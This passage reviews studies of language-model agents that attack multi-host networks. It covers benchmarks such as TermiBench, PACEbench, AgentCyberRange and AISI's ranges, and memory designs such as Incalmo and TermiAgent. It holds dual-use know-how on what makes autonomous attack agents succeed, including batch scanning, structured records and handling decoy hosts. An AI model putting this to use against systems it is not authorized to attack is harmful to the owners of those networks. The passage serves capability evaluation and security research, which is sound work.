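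In *Shell or Nothing*, Mai, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on Auto-Pen-Bench, a set of 33 capture-the-flag tasks. The original instructions for these tasks contain hints, in one case a working username and password and the location of the hidden string. Mai and colleagues cut each instruction down to the address range and the goal, then tested two agents again, their own TermiAgent and an earlier system called VulnBot. They gave each agent five attempts at a task and counted it as solved if any attempt worked.

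Using DeepSeek-V3, TermiAgent solved 15 tasks with the hints and 8 without them, while VulnBot solved 9 with them and 3 without. Using Qwen3-30B, a smaller open model, TermiAgent fell from 15 to 10 and VulnBot from 7 to 2. Removing the hints therefore cut each agent's successes by a third or more, even though the targets in this set have no benign services to distract it. Because there are only 33 tasks, the differences between the agents are less certain than the general fall.

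### Benign services and patched hosts

Liu and colleagues required benign services in every AgentCyberRange network, but measuring the effect of those services takes an experiment that varies their number. Mai and colleagues ran such an experiment on single hosts with a second test set, TermiBench.

Mai and colleagues built TermiBench's 510 hosts from 30 published flaws in 25 products. Each host runs one vulnerable service, either alone or beside one, three, five or seven benign ones. The benign services come from the 14 most common applications in internet-wide scan data. Mai and colleagues stopped at seven because, according to the same data, most home computing environments run no more than that. The agent receives only an address range, and it succeeds if it gains a shell (an interactive command line) on the host.

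They tested 230 of these hosts: all 30 without benign services, and a random 50 from each of the other four groups. An agent again had five attempts per host and needed only one success. This is generous, because an agent with a 13% chance on each independent attempt would succeed on about half of the hosts. RangeBench counts a single attempt, so its scores are not comparable with these.

Mai and colleagues ran both agents with four different models, for a total of 920 tests per agent. VulnBot succeeded in only 27 tests, 21 of them on hosts with up to four services. Mai and colleagues conclude from this that VulnBot can't cope with many benign services. But those hosts made up 130 of the 230, so they would have produced more successes even if the number of services made no difference. VulnBot succeeded in about 4% of tests on hosts with up to four services and 1.5% on hosts with six or eight.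 The table shows the combined results for all four models.

| Services on the host | Tests per agent | VulnBot successes | TermiAgent successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 6 (5%) | 52 (43%) |
| 2 | 200 | 10 (5%) | 98 (49%) |
| 4 | 200 | 5 (2.5%) | 89 (45%) |
| 6 | 200 | 3 (1.5%) | 102 (51%) |
| 8 | 200 | 3 (1.5%) | 107 (54%) |

The decline for VulnBot may be real, but it is based on 27 successes, 15 of them with DeepSeek-V3. VulnBot also had problems unrelated to the number of services. With GPT-5, its software couldn't run many of the long, complicated commands the model produced, and it took over just 3 of the 230 hosts.

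TermiAgent's success rate did not fall steadily as the number of services on a host rose. With DeepSeek-V3, it fell from 62% on hosts with two services to 48% on hosts with eight, but with Qwen3-30B it rose from 40% to 72%. The published numbers also contain an error. For Qwen3-8B, the smallest of the four models, the five groups add up to 111 successes, but the stated total is 131. The missing 20 probably belong to the group with four services, where that model's figure is oddly low. Adding them would raise the overall rate for that group from 45% to 55%, and there would still be no steady decline. Mai and colleagues also write that TermiAgent took over more than half of the hosts with every model, but with GPT-5 it took over 91 of 230, or 40%.

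The agents may differ partly because of how they keep records. TermiAgent shows the model only the memories relevant to its current step, and the next section covers Mai and colleagues' test without that feature. TermiAgent also has a library of more than a thousand ready-made attacks, so it can often test a suspicious service instead of guessing. Each host runs at most eight services, so TermiAgent may be able to try everything plausible, much as an attacker could examine all fifteen machines at the accountancy firm.

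TermiBench probably makes triage easier than it is in a real network. Its benign services are common programs such as databases and mail servers, while most of its vulnerable services are different products, so an agent could do well by recognising the unusual name on the list. Only a few products, including Samba and Redis, appear in both groups. In a real company, an agent would often have to tell an unpatched copy of a program from a patched one. The 50 hosts with eight services are also not matched to the 50 with two, because they are a separate random draw with a different mix of flaws. RangeBench avoids this mismatch by reusing the same chains at every size.

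*PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) mixed vulnerable and patched hosts instead of services. Agents first attacked 17 known flaws, each on its own host. They then faced seven networks without knowing how many hosts were vulnerable, and some of these networks also contained fully patched installations of common applications. Only four of the seven models scored above zero on the mixed networks, and all four did worse there than on single hosts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of them, fell from 0.41 out of 1 on single hosts to 0.26 on the mixed networks, and o4-mini fell from 0.29 to 0.16.

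These averages could reflect a different selection of flaws, so the clearest evidence is a single case in which several models exploited a flaw when its host was the only one, but none exploited it in a mixed network. The published description of this case is inconsistent, because the text attributes the failure to benign hosts but the network's label puts it in a group where every host is vulnerable. If the label is right, the models failed with several real targets and no decoys. Either way, more hosts made a known flaw harder to exploit. Models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families often stopped because the history of the attack no longer fitted in their context windows.

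### Layout and variety

The links between hosts can also change an agent's results. *DefenderBench* (Zhang, Côté and colleagues, 2025) tested language models in CyberBattleSim, a simulator in which the model picks from three kinds of action and receives a text description of the result. It compared a chain of 12 hosts, where the same pattern repeats from host to host, with an irregular network. An agent's score was the share of hosts it controlled after at most 100 steps, averaged over five runs.

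Four models captured the whole chain every time, but only one of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also captured the whole irregular network. It needed 75 steps on average for the irregular network and 50 for the chain. Llama 3.3 70B, which had finished the chain fastest, captured only a third of the irregular network. OpenAI's o3 captured 83% of the chain but only 20% of the irregular network, though a few models, such as GPT-4.1, scored the same on both.

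The irregular network was probably smaller than the chain. The weakest models never got beyond their starting host, which gave them a score of 8.3% in the chain, or one host in twelve. The lowest scores in the irregular network were 16.7%, or one in six. If the irregular network did have about six hosts, it was harder for most of these models than the twelve-host chain because they couldn't repeat the same move there. The two networks may differ in other ways too, and a simulator with three kinds of action leaves out most of the work of reading scan results.

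None of these experiments varies operating system, vendor or patch level while keeping everything else the same, so they don't measure the effect of heterogeneity. All hosts in RangeBench are Linux containers. The mix of background hosts also changes as their number grows, so part of the apparent size effect could be an effect of variety. *AEGIS* describes two agents working on the CIDeX network, whose mix of systems never changed. *PACEbench* comes closest to varying patch level because some of its hosts are fully patched, but its networks also differ in other ways. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) studies decoy hosts that defenders set up to attract attackers. Its agent chose among 20 hosts that mostly offered remote logins and web pages, and the paper lists this lack of diversity as a limitation.

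RangeBench's design could support the missing experiment. Researchers could place the same chain among 50 background hosts built from two templates, and then among 50 that are all different. At 150 tokens per description, the agent would need about 300 tokens to describe the background in the first network and 7,500 in the second. Both fit easily into any current context window, so a lower success rate in the second network would have to come from extra work, distraction or poor choices.

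### Simulated networks of up to 1,000 hosts

Researchers varied the size of simulated networks before agents built on language models existed. Some of their simulated attackers used reinforcement learning, learning by trial and error with a numerical reward for success. *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* compares how such attackers perform as the number of machines grows and, separately, as the number of exploitable services grows. A machine in this kind of simulator is an entry in a configuration file, so adding more takes almost no work. But the attacker receives structured facts about each machine, whereas an agent on a real network has to extract them from pages of scan output.

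Örsdemir, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Decision Models Help LLM-Driven Network Discovery?*, simulated agents built on language models exploring networks of 10, 100 and 1,000 hosts. The agent had ten minutes to find the hosts and their open ports, which are the numbered channels on which services listen, and then to identify the software running on each host. They repeated each condition 20 times. They based part of the simulation on measurements from a real test network of 30 containers, including the behaviour of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. For a stronger commercial model, they assumed the response times and the share of useful commands, so the results for that model follow from those assumptions and not from observing an agent.

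How the agent scanned mattered far more than the size of the network. When the stronger model requested scans of one host at a time, it found 100% of the open ports among 10 hosts, 52.2% among 100 and 5.4% among 1,000. When it planned scans of batches of hosts and the scaffold ran them, it found 100% at all three sizes.

Host-by-host scanning collapsed mostly because the agent ran out of time. Each step took about 11 seconds, so the agent had time for only 56 steps, enough to cover less than 6% of 1,000 hosts. Even a perfect planner that scanned one host at a time would have found only 39% of the ports in ten minutes. The stronger model never came close to filling its context window, but the small model did, because its window holds only 4,096 tokens and the record of 1,000 hosts grew towards 16,000. At that network size, the small model found none of the ports when it scanned host by host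 and 91.6% when it scanned in batches.

A single decoy host could also disrupt the agent's work. Örsdemir and colleagues included decoys that appear to have 780 open ports and keep the scanner waiting. In the 100-host network, one such decoy increased the model's input from 2,248 tokens to 4,812, more than the small model's context window could hold. In the 10-host network, the stronger model scanned the decoy in all 20 runs when it worked in batches, losing five of its ten minutes each time. When a second, faster model checked each command before it ran, the decoy was scanned in only 5 of 20 runs. But the checks took time, and at 1,000 hosts they lowered the small model's result from 91.6% to 83.3%.

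These results support the earlier point that software can handle most of the enumeration if the agent doesn't examine hosts one by one. They don't show that an agent can use the resulting list, because the simulated task ends when each host's software is identified, before the agent has to choose a host to attack. The fixed time limit also exaggerates the failure of host-by-host scanning, and Örsdemir and colleagues recommend allowing more time for larger networks in future tests.

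### Why the measured decline can't be extended to thousands of hosts

RangeBench gives the only measured success rates here for the same attacks at several network sizes. Any estimate for a network of 8,000 hosts based on its trend depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. The table extends Kimi-K3's results under three simple rules, each of which exactly matches the model's measured rates at 7 and 50 hosts.

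| Assumed rule | 12 hosts | 31 hosts | 250 hosts | 8,000 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 57.3% | 53.9% | not tested | not tested |
| Same loss for every added host | 59.6% | 54.9% | 1% | 0% |
| Same loss in points for every doubling | 57.9% | 52.8% | 42% | 23% |
| Same proportional loss for every doubling | 57.7% | 52.6% | 43% | 31% |

If each added host lowers the success rate by the same number of points, the rate reaches zero near 250 hosts. If each doubling of the number of hosts lowers it by the same number of points, Kimi-K3 would still complete about 23% of the attacks among 8,000 hosts. The two doubling rules fit the measured rate better at 12 hosts, and the straight line fits slightly better at 31. But with 287 runs, each measured rate has a margin of error of about six points either way, so the data can't show which rule is right. Irregularities in the published figures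 make small differences in fit even less useful.

The true curve may not be smooth. At 50 hosts, the agent's record of the network takes about 7,500 tokens, far below the limit of current context windows, so RangeBench would not show a sharp drop in performance that begins when the record becomes too long. The time limit could cause another break in the curve. At 1.7 extra calls per host and 19 seconds per call, Kimi-K3 would need about 73 hours for 8,000 hosts, so almost every run would reach the limit long before the agent finished exploring.

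The decline could also level off. RangeBench told the agent which services to look for, and in the simulation by Örsdemir and colleagues, batch scanning found every open port among 1,000 hosts in ten minutes. An agent that scanned in batches and searched the results for the named service might do nearly as well among 8,000 hosts as among 50, but an agent without directions would have no named service to search for.

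A real network of 8,000 hosts would also probably have more weak hosts than RangeBench's three, so an attacker who would accept any foothold might succeed more often on a larger network. Peng and colleagues similarly conclude that existing multi-host test environments are too small, simple and static to support direct conclusions about large enterprise networks.

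## Experiments that change how the agent keeps its records

RangeBench and TermiBench measure what happens when the network changes. Other researchers have kept the network fixed and changed how an agent records what it learns. Their results are relevant to large networks because an agent that loses track of 30 hosts is unlikely to keep track of 8,000.

### What an agent can lose track of

A few hours into an attack on the accountancy firm, the attacker needs more than a list of hosts. It needs to know where each scan started, because the file server shows different services to the internet and to the web server. For each password, it needs to record the source and which logins the password has opened or failed to open. It should also record why an attempt failed, since a busy server and a patched server call for different next steps. And it has to remember which machine its current commands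 are running on.

An agent can lose a finding it already had. Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026), in *Big Enough to Break Out*, reviewed three runs in which an agent using Kimi K2.5, an open model, stalled on practice machines. In one run, the agent analysed a recording of network traffic, then analysed it again as though it had never done so. Some findings are lost as soon as they arrive, when the model summarises the output. In VulnBot's logs, Wang and colleagues found cases where the hidden string appeared in the middle of a long output, but the model's summary recorded only that the agent had collected some settings.

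Repeated work slows an agent down even when its attack succeeds. In one trial that Singer and colleagues describe, an agent using the small model Haiku 3.5 took over all 15 of a network's web servers twice, which wasted 35 minutes.

Outdated information is harder to notice. An outside scan of a network becomes unreliable once the agent has a foothold, as in the three networks where Incalmo failed. VulnBot made a related mistake on long tasks when it lost track of which machine it was working on and searched for the hidden string on the attacker's own computer.

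An agent may also record something that was never true. VulnBot sometimes declared success when it had only worked out how an attack might go. In other runs it gained control of the host but recorded the attempt as a failure, then took a detour that roughly doubled the length of the run.

Finally, an agent can stay too long on one target, as happened in all three stalled runs that Lovelace and colleagues reviewed. One agent spent about ten cycles guessing passwords for a remote login although it had already found the file that revealed the password. This is the least clear case of a memory failure, because the agent still had access to the evidence it needed.

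### Four ways to keep records

The simplest improvement on a bare transcript is to restart from a summary, as the scaffold in the university test does. But the model then has to decide what to keep before it knows what will matter. Singer and colleagues point out that a clue on one host may mean nothing until the agent has taken several more steps on another.

A written task tree stores the plan as well as the findings. The overall goal is at the top, and smaller tasks branch off below it, each marked as done, failed or open, so the agent can see what it has left to try. For the accountancy firm, one branch might read "reach the payroll database", then "take over the web server (done)", then "log in to the file server (open)". But the model maintains the tree as text, so each change can introduce errors, and the tree grows with every finding. Wang and colleagues argue that a text tree can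 easily outgrow the context window on a real network.

A structured store is a database of hosts, services, accounts and access. Software fills it from the output of scans and other tools, and the model queries it as needed. Like the searchable file of scan results described earlier, it saves space in the context window but helps only when the model makes the right query. It also holds only the kinds of facts its designers planned for.

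With selective recall, the full record stays in storage, and software chooses which parts to show the model at each step. The model doesn't have to know what to ask for, but it gets no warning if the software leaves out a fact it needs.

Many agents combine these methods, which makes it difficult to work out from their scores which one helped.

### PentestGPT's task tree

PentestGPT, published in 2024, is the usual starting point for this research. It uses three separate sessions with a language model. The first maintains the task tree and picks the next task, the second turns that task into commands, and the third condenses the tools' output before it goes to the first. In the original version, a person ran the commands.

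According to Lovelace and colleagues, the original evaluation covered 13 practice machines, divided into 182 subtasks. PentestGPT did better than language models without the tree, but loss of context within a session was still the most common cause of failed runs. PentestGPT also gave too much weight to its most recent findings.

Later tests of PentestGPT give little evidence about whether the tree works, because the agent failed long before it had collected enough information for its records to matter. When Singer and colleagues tried it on networks from MHBench, it gave up after at most six commands. Mai and colleagues ran an automated version against 230 hosts with four models, and it took over none of the hosts. In more than half of those attempts, it produced a scan command with a placeholder in place of the target's address.

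PentestGPT did better in a test by Wang and colleagues, who used a newer model and had a person carry out its commands. It solved 29% of a set of web security puzzles but none of the hard ones.

### Incalmo and its structured store

Singer and colleagues first ran existing systems on ten MHBench networks, with five trials for most of them. These systems included PentestGPT, two other published agents, a bare scaffold whose instructions came partly from a security expert, and Caldera, a tool that automates attacks without a language model. Only the bare scaffold captured any critical assets, the key hosts or data the attacker was supposed to reach. They then ran this scaffold on all forty networks with its best model, Sonnet 4. It succeeded on three and never captured more than 24% of a network's critical assets.

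Judging by the logs, poor records seem to have been only part of the problem. Depending on the model and the network, 47% to 90% of the bare scaffold's tasks had nothing to do with any working attack, such as attempts on services that had no weakness. It also carried out 6% to 41% of its tasks incorrectly, and even perfect records would not have corrected errors such as badly written commands.

Incalmo therefore changes how the agent acts as well as how it keeps records. The model chooses among five broad tasks: scanning, moving to another host, gaining higher privileges, searching a host for information, and copying data out. Ordinary software then carries out the chosen task. Anthropic, which worked on the toolkit with Carnegie Mellon University, compares Incalmo to a translator that turns a model's plans into specific computer commands.

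The software also writes the results into a structured store that the model can query. A second service searches the store for possible routes to a target, and a third maintains access to the hosts the agent already controls.

With Sonnet 4, and with no one defending the networks, Incalmo succeeded on 37 of the 40 networks, and on 28 of them it succeeded in all five trials. The bar for success was fairly low, since capturing one critical asset in one of the five trials was enough. Incalmo captured every critical asset on nine networks and at least half of them on 21.

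Singer and colleagues then removed parts of Incalmo and tested the remainder on the original ten networks with ten models from 2024 or 2025. In one version, they kept the store and the route search but replaced the five broad tasks with 19 narrower actions, such as reading a file. No model succeeded on any network. In the other version, they kept the broad tasks but did not let the model query the store or the route search. The models succeeded on one to five fewer networks than with the complete system.

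The records helped only when the model also had a reliable way to act on them. The second test probably understates their value, because it measures only what the model gains from seeing them. The software that carried out the tasks could still use the store and the route search, and no version of Incalmo ran without the records. In one example, Singer and colleagues compare GPT-4o mini without access to the records, which succeeded on three networks, with GPT-4o with access, which succeeded on eight. This comparison may overstate the gain, because GPT-4o is the larger model.

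The main weakness of a structured store, also seen in Incalmo's logs, is that the model may not query it. In many trials the model could have asked for further routes after capturing its first asset but never did, and in some it stopped there. Singer and colleagues speculate that models have seen few examples of this kind of tool in training. The agent that captured 15 web servers twice was also using Incalmo, so the store probably held the information that would have prevented the repetition.

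The route search tries every possible path, so it may be too slow for very large networks. Singer and colleagues found it fast enough for networks with hundreds of hosts but didn't test it with thousands. Incalmo later failed on the university's live network, for reasons discussed with the evidence from real networks.

### What TermiAgent lost without selective recall

Mai and colleagues ran a cleaner test of record keeping. Their agent, TermiAgent, stores everything it does in a tree that branches from the target host to its services and then to the possible attacks on each service. Before each step, the software gives the model only the records on the path from the agent's current position back to the root. An agent examining the printer's settings page would see its earlier work on that page and on the printer, but nothing about the printer's other service.

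The software also gives the model session that plans the attack a brief account of progress, and gives the one that writes commands more detail about what earlier commands returned. Mai and colleagues avoided the more common method of retrieving records by similarity of meaning, because addresses and port numbers have little meaning to compare.

Mai and colleagues tested TermiAgent's selective recall by giving the model, Qwen3-30B, the whole tree at every step and keeping everything else the same. TermiAgent had taken over 118 of 230 hosts with selective recall, and it lost 79 of those 118 (67%) without it. Removing its library of ready-made attacks instead had a much smaller effect, lowering the total from 118 to 83.

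This is the largest measured effect of record keeping in these studies. The full record contained everything in the selected part, so the extra text made the results worse, either by distracting the model or by overflowing its context window. But a small open model may benefit more from a short input than the best current models would.

The losses do not show that selective recall becomes more important as the number of services grows. Mai and colleagues take them as a sign that it does, since the largest number, nearly 20, came from hosts with eight services. But TermiAgent had taken over more hosts in that group than in any other, 36 of the 118, and it lost a little over half of those, compared with about 72% of the rest.

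The design may also fit single hosts better than networks. Mai and colleagues describe the branches of the tree as independent, which is mostly true of separate services on one host. In a network, an attacker often needs to combine findings from different branches, for example by using a password from the web server to log in to the file server. If the software showed the model only the current branch, the password could be missing when the agent needed it. TermiBench couldn't reveal this problem because each test ends once the agent controls the host, before it has to move to another.

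### Graphs of facts in Intentest and ChainGraph

Intentest, an agent built by Wang and colleagues (September 2026), uses a stricter kind of structured store. Its database is a graph of facts that the agent has verified and intents, which are things to try next. Each intent must build on facts already in the graph, and carrying it out can add new facts. An agent in the accountancy firm could not plan a login to the file server until the graph contained a working password or some other verified reason to try.

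This rule guards against false beliefs, because an agent can't base its next step on a guess. The graph also reduces repeated work, since each intent has a status and agents can see when another agent has claimed it. If a task runs out of time, the model gets another 90 seconds to record what it learned. Facts in the graph are permanent, which suits a puzzle that never changes but may be a weakness on a live network, where a recorded password could stop working if an administrator changes it.

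Wang and colleagues compared Intentest with five other systems, all using the model DeepSeek V4 Pro. Their published percentages correspond to 34 web security puzzles, which gives these counts.

| System | Easy (11) | Medium (11) | Hard (12) | All (34) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentest | 11 | 10 | 9 | 30 (88.2%) |
| VulnBot | 8 | 4 | 3 | 15 (44.1%) |
| Claude Code | 9 | 5 | 0 | 14 (41.2%) |
| Pentest-R1 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 12 (35.3%) |
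| PentestGPT | 7 | 3 | 0 | 10 (29.4%) |
| PentestAgent | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 (8.8%) |

Intentest's lead was largest on the hard puzzles, which often require connecting a small early discovery with something learned much later. Claude Code, a general programming agent from Anthropic, did nearly as well as Intentest on the easy puzzles but solved none of the hard ones.

These results fit the idea that a graph of verified facts helps on long tasks, but they don't isolate the graph's effect. The ablation left the graph in place and removed a module that suggests next steps based on records of past attacks. Without that module, Intentest solved the same number of puzzles but took an average of 11 rounds per success instead of 7. Wang and colleagues say they could not remove the graph without rebuilding the whole system, so they use VulnBot, whose agents share plain-text notes, as a rough substitute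 for a system without one. They acknowledge that VulnBot also differs in its tools and organisation.

The puzzles test long tasks, but most involve a single web application or a small section of a network, so the graph stays small. Wang and colleagues list large, varied networks and movement between subnets among the conditions they did not test.

*Thinking in Graphs* (dos Santos, 2026) describes ChainGraph, a design for attacks that cross several hosts. It connects an ordinary coding agent to a graph database whose links show which weakness or login makes the next step possible. The agent can then query the database for a route to the target instead of working one out from its notes. Software saves the raw output behind each finding so that a person can check the finding. The route search uses only findings that the agent has marked as confirmed.

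According to dos Santos, this cut the text the model had to read for one question by about 98%, from roughly 3,500 tokens to 54. The figure comes from a single query on a five-host graph that dos Santos wrote by hand, and all 3,500 tokens would fit easily in any current context window. The test also leaves out the hardest part, filling the graph from real scan output, which dos Santos names as the main open problem. A search can return the right route only if the agent has already recorded every link along it.

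### Extra memory that made no difference

Lovelace and colleagues expected better records to help. They added notes on what the agent had already explored to two versions of PentestGPT. The older version used Kimi K2.5 and had a person run its commands, while the newer one used Claude Opus 4.8 and worked alone. The targets were single practice machines with published solutions, so the models may have seen the answers in training.

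The newer version already keeps its records outside the model. Ordinary software saves every observation in a database, then gives the planning model a limited selection, including open tasks, the four most recently closed tasks and a few recent observations. This selection can leave out older findings, which the added notes were supposed to restore.

The newer version solved all three machines in every counted run, with or without the notes. On one machine it needed an average of 6.3 planning decisions with the notes and 9.0 without them. Each average comes from three runs, and costs varied a lot between identical runs, from $1.84 to $10.28 on another machine without the notes. Lovelace and colleagues attribute none of the difference to the notes, because the agent never repeated an identical task in either condition; the targets were too short for it to lose track of anything.

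Keeping notes slowed the older version of the agent. The model had to write them itself, which raised its average reasoning time per cycle from 99 seconds to 287. Lovelace and colleagues tested the notes in this version only on the easiest machine, which the agent solved in every run with or without them. In the newer version, software copied the notes automatically, but during development the part of the agent that carries out tasks used up turns reading them and stopped one step short of full control of a machine. Lovelace and colleagues then gave only the planning model access to the notes.

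Three longer runs on a harder machine used Claude Opus 5 without the extra notes. In each run, the agent used all 60 of its allowed planning decisions without gaining access. It created 24 to 26 enumeration tasks and 27 to 32 testing tasks per run, and two runs ended with no recorded exploitation attempt. It never repeated an identical task, but it returned to the same two services 20 to 25 times, each time with a slightly different question.

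Lovelace and colleagues conclude that planning limited the agent in these runs, because it had collected plenty of information but failed to settle on one attack and pursue it. This is reasonable evidence that keeping findings available isn't enough, though three exploratory runs can't show how common the problem is. The experiment also doesn't show that external records are unnecessary, because the newer agent had a database throughout.

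### Whether the records have to live outside the model

Dos Santos concludes from earlier work that "state must live outside the model". On this view, agents fail at attacks with many steps because a context window is the wrong place to keep a chain of findings, and the same model would succeed with a database. Dos Santos cites their own earlier benchmark on a Windows practice network, where models covered 21% to 54% of the attack paths when used directly and 96% to 100% inside a structured scaffold. The scaffold also organised the agent's work in other ways, so the gain can't be credited to its records alone.

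Similarly, small models using Incalmo did better than larger models using the bare scaffold on nine of ten networks. Singer and colleagues conclude that how the system is organised matters more than model size.

Others argue that stronger models need less of this support. Anthropic claims that a million-token window removes the need to prune an agent's history, and Lovelace and colleagues suggest that attacking ability will improve with models' planning rather than with better memory systems. The comparison by Peng and colleagues offers some evidence for this view. Two general coding agents with short instructions, Kimi CLI and Claude Code, scored 72 and 69 on a set of web security puzzles and beat most of the thirteen specialised frameworks.

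In the same study, however, Peng and colleagues call memory management a key factor in performance, and they found that poor memory design made some multi-agent systems worse. On a puzzle that required combining several weaknesses, only about 17% of runs completed the whole chain, and explicit memory structures helped agents keep the information they needed. Simple scaffolds may do well on most puzzles because most puzzles don't require much record keeping.

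The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Claude Code has a built-in memory, which Lovelace and colleagues had to switch off for their experiments, and a coding agent that saves notes to a file already keeps records outside its context window. So part of the disagreement is about whether developers should design the store in advance or let the model organise its own notes. Either way, the scan results for a network of 8,000 hosts would need an external file. It is harder to decide how the agent should record its access, failed attempts and plan.

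An experiment could distinguish between the two views by giving one model the same tools on the same network and changing only how it keeps its records. One version would keep the full transcript, another would let the model write its own notes, and a third would use a structured store. Researchers would then repeat the test with older and newer models and at several network sizes. If developers need to design the store, its advantage should persist with the newest models and grow with the network. If stronger models need less support, the advantage should shrink from one generation to the next, even on the largest networks. The results might also be mixed, with newer models managing 50 hosts without a designed store but still needing one for thousands.

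Researchers would need to count lost findings, repeated tasks and attempts based on outdated facts as well as successes, because two versions of the agent can have the same success rate when neither has lost anything. Incalmo's ablation with ten models comes closest to this design, but its networks have at most 50 hosts and its newest models are from 2025.

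## Results from multi-host cyber ranges of fixed size

Many published scores for attacks across several hosts come from ranges with a fixed layout. Every agent tested on a given range faces the same hosts, weaknesses and route inward, so the scores are useful for comparing models. The ranges also differ in size, but ordering their scores by size to look for a trend may be misleading.

### Six systems on AgentCyberRange

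Liu and colleagues ran six systems on all eight AgentCyberRange networks. Each system combined a model with a general coding agent, such as GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex or Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code. An agent began with only the addresses of the entry points, the services it could reach from outside. It had to break into one of them and work inward through several subnets. Only a few hosts connected one subnet to the next, so no agent could scan the whole network from its starting point. The six systems had the same tools and instructions, and each made three attempts at every network, with a limit of 500 steps and two hours per attempt.

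The score is the share of target hosts across all eight ranges that the agent took over. The published percentages fit a total of 41 targets, so GPT-5.5's 31.7% is 13 of them. Liu and colleagues then repeated the test after giving the agent a map of each network, and again with the map plus the specific weaknesses and other hints, such as where to find a leaked password. The first three result columns below are averages over three attempts. The last column counts a target if the agent took it over in any of the three attempts without hints.

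| Model | No hints | Map | Map and weaknesses | No hints, any of three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 32.5% | 46.3% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15.0% | 10.6% | 30.1% | 22.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 13.0% | 13.0% | 17.9% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 12.2% | 10.6% | 16.2% | 19.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11.4% | 10.6% | 14.7% | 19.5% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 5.7% | 6.5% | 13.0% | 12.2% |

The map made almost no difference, as in RangeBench. Liu and colleagues explain that an agent with a map still has to work out which hosts matter, get access to the inner subnets and link several steps together. Naming the weaknesses helped every model, but even then GPT-5.5 missed more than half of the targets in an average attempt. Poor target choice therefore can't fully explain the low scores, because the agents also failed against hosts whose weaknesses they knew.

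The limits affected some systems more than others. GLM-5.1 averaged 111 minutes per attempt without hints, compared with 85 for GPT-5.5, so the two-hour limit probably cut off many of GLM-5.1's runs. Claude Opus 4.7 refused to continue in 12 runs for safety reasons. Liu and colleagues left those runs out, so its scores come from fewer attempts.

Liu and colleagues plot the results for each range as curves but give no table. They report that the best agents took over nearly everything in some ranges and got no further than the entry point in others, but they don't relate these differences to the number of hosts. Eight ranges with between 15 and 23 hosts would be a poor test of size anyway, particularly as the smallest range requires the most kinds of attack technique. It requires seven of the twelve kinds that Liu and colleagues count, while the largest requires four.

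### Wasted steps and unread pages

Agents spent many steps on hosts that had no usable weakness, although their instructions warned them not to divide their effort equally among hardened and decoy entry points. Liu and colleagues say that an experienced tester would rank hosts by the services they expose, the passwords the tester holds for them and what they are likely to lead to, and that current agents often can't do this. They base this on representative failed runs and don't count the wasted steps, so the scale of the problem is unknown. It appeared even with about 20 hosts, where an agent with 500 steps has roughly 25 for each.

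GPT-5.5 sometimes sorted through the hosts well. In one run on a 21-host range, it checked the outer services and dismissed several, including an empty data cache, before breaking into a reporting server. A database on that server held an administrator's login for a website in the next subnet, and GPT-5.5 used that login to continue inward. It reached a host in the third subnet but never found the login for the last target.

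Agents also missed information on hosts they already controlled. In one range, the intended route started with a company wiki. Its pages contained a login for the company's code repository, and the code there revealed a flaw in another application. Agents broke into the wiki but never found the login because they didn't search the pages systematically. None of the six systems completed this route without hints, and neither did a newer version of PentestGPT. This failure apparently happened on the smallest of the eight networks, since the products involved match those in the 15-host range.

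A separate part of the study suggests that deeper flaws are harder to find even within a single application. Liu and colleagues gave the same systems 15 web applications with 110 known flaws. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions from the starting page, but only 11% of those six interactions away.

Results also varied between identical runs. In one attempt on the 21-host range, GPT-5.5 tried a ready-made attack on a message server and failed. In another, it wrote its own and took over the host. Without hints, GPT-5.5 averaged 13 targets per attempt but reached 18 different targets over three attempts. Kimi 2.6 reached five targets in the single attempt that Liu and colleagues list separately, but averaged little more than two over all three. Because results vary this much, one run on each of two ranges can't show which range is harder.

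### The Last Ones

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, has a range called The Last Ones. It simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network with about 20 hosts in four subnets. The agent starts inside the network without any logins and has to reach a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete solution. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 runs and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The Decoder later reported that GPT-5.5 finished 2 of 10 runs. By May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that GPT-5.5 had finished 3 of 10 runs and a newer version of Mythos Preview 6 of 10.

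Ten runs are too few to measure these success rates precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate of about 11% to 60%, and six in ten with 31% to 83%. The evidence for improvement is stronger than these overlapping intervals suggest, because the newer version also solved a second AISI range that the earlier one had failed.

AISI let each run use up to 100 million tokens, and models were still making progress at that limit, so the success rates depend on the budget as well as the model. A run that long cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. GLM-5.2, an open model, got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released less than seven months earlier. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result by then.

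AISI points out that the number of steps an agent completes doesn't explain why it stopped. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It may have lacked the skill for the next step, or it may have failed to sustain a long plan. The curves would look the same in both cases, but only the second would be evidence of the record-keeping problems described earlier.

In its April post, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview can attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone has given it access to the network. Most of AISI's reasons for limiting its conclusion to such systems concern defence. The range had no defenders and few of the security tools that companies use, and agents faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI doesn't discuss what would change if the network were larger.

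### A range without a planted route

AISI has since built a harder range called Zero Energy, which imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its Windows machines and accounts are divided into three separately managed groups for corporate, administrative and research work. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no planted route for an attacker (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The agent's task was to gain administrative control of the research group.

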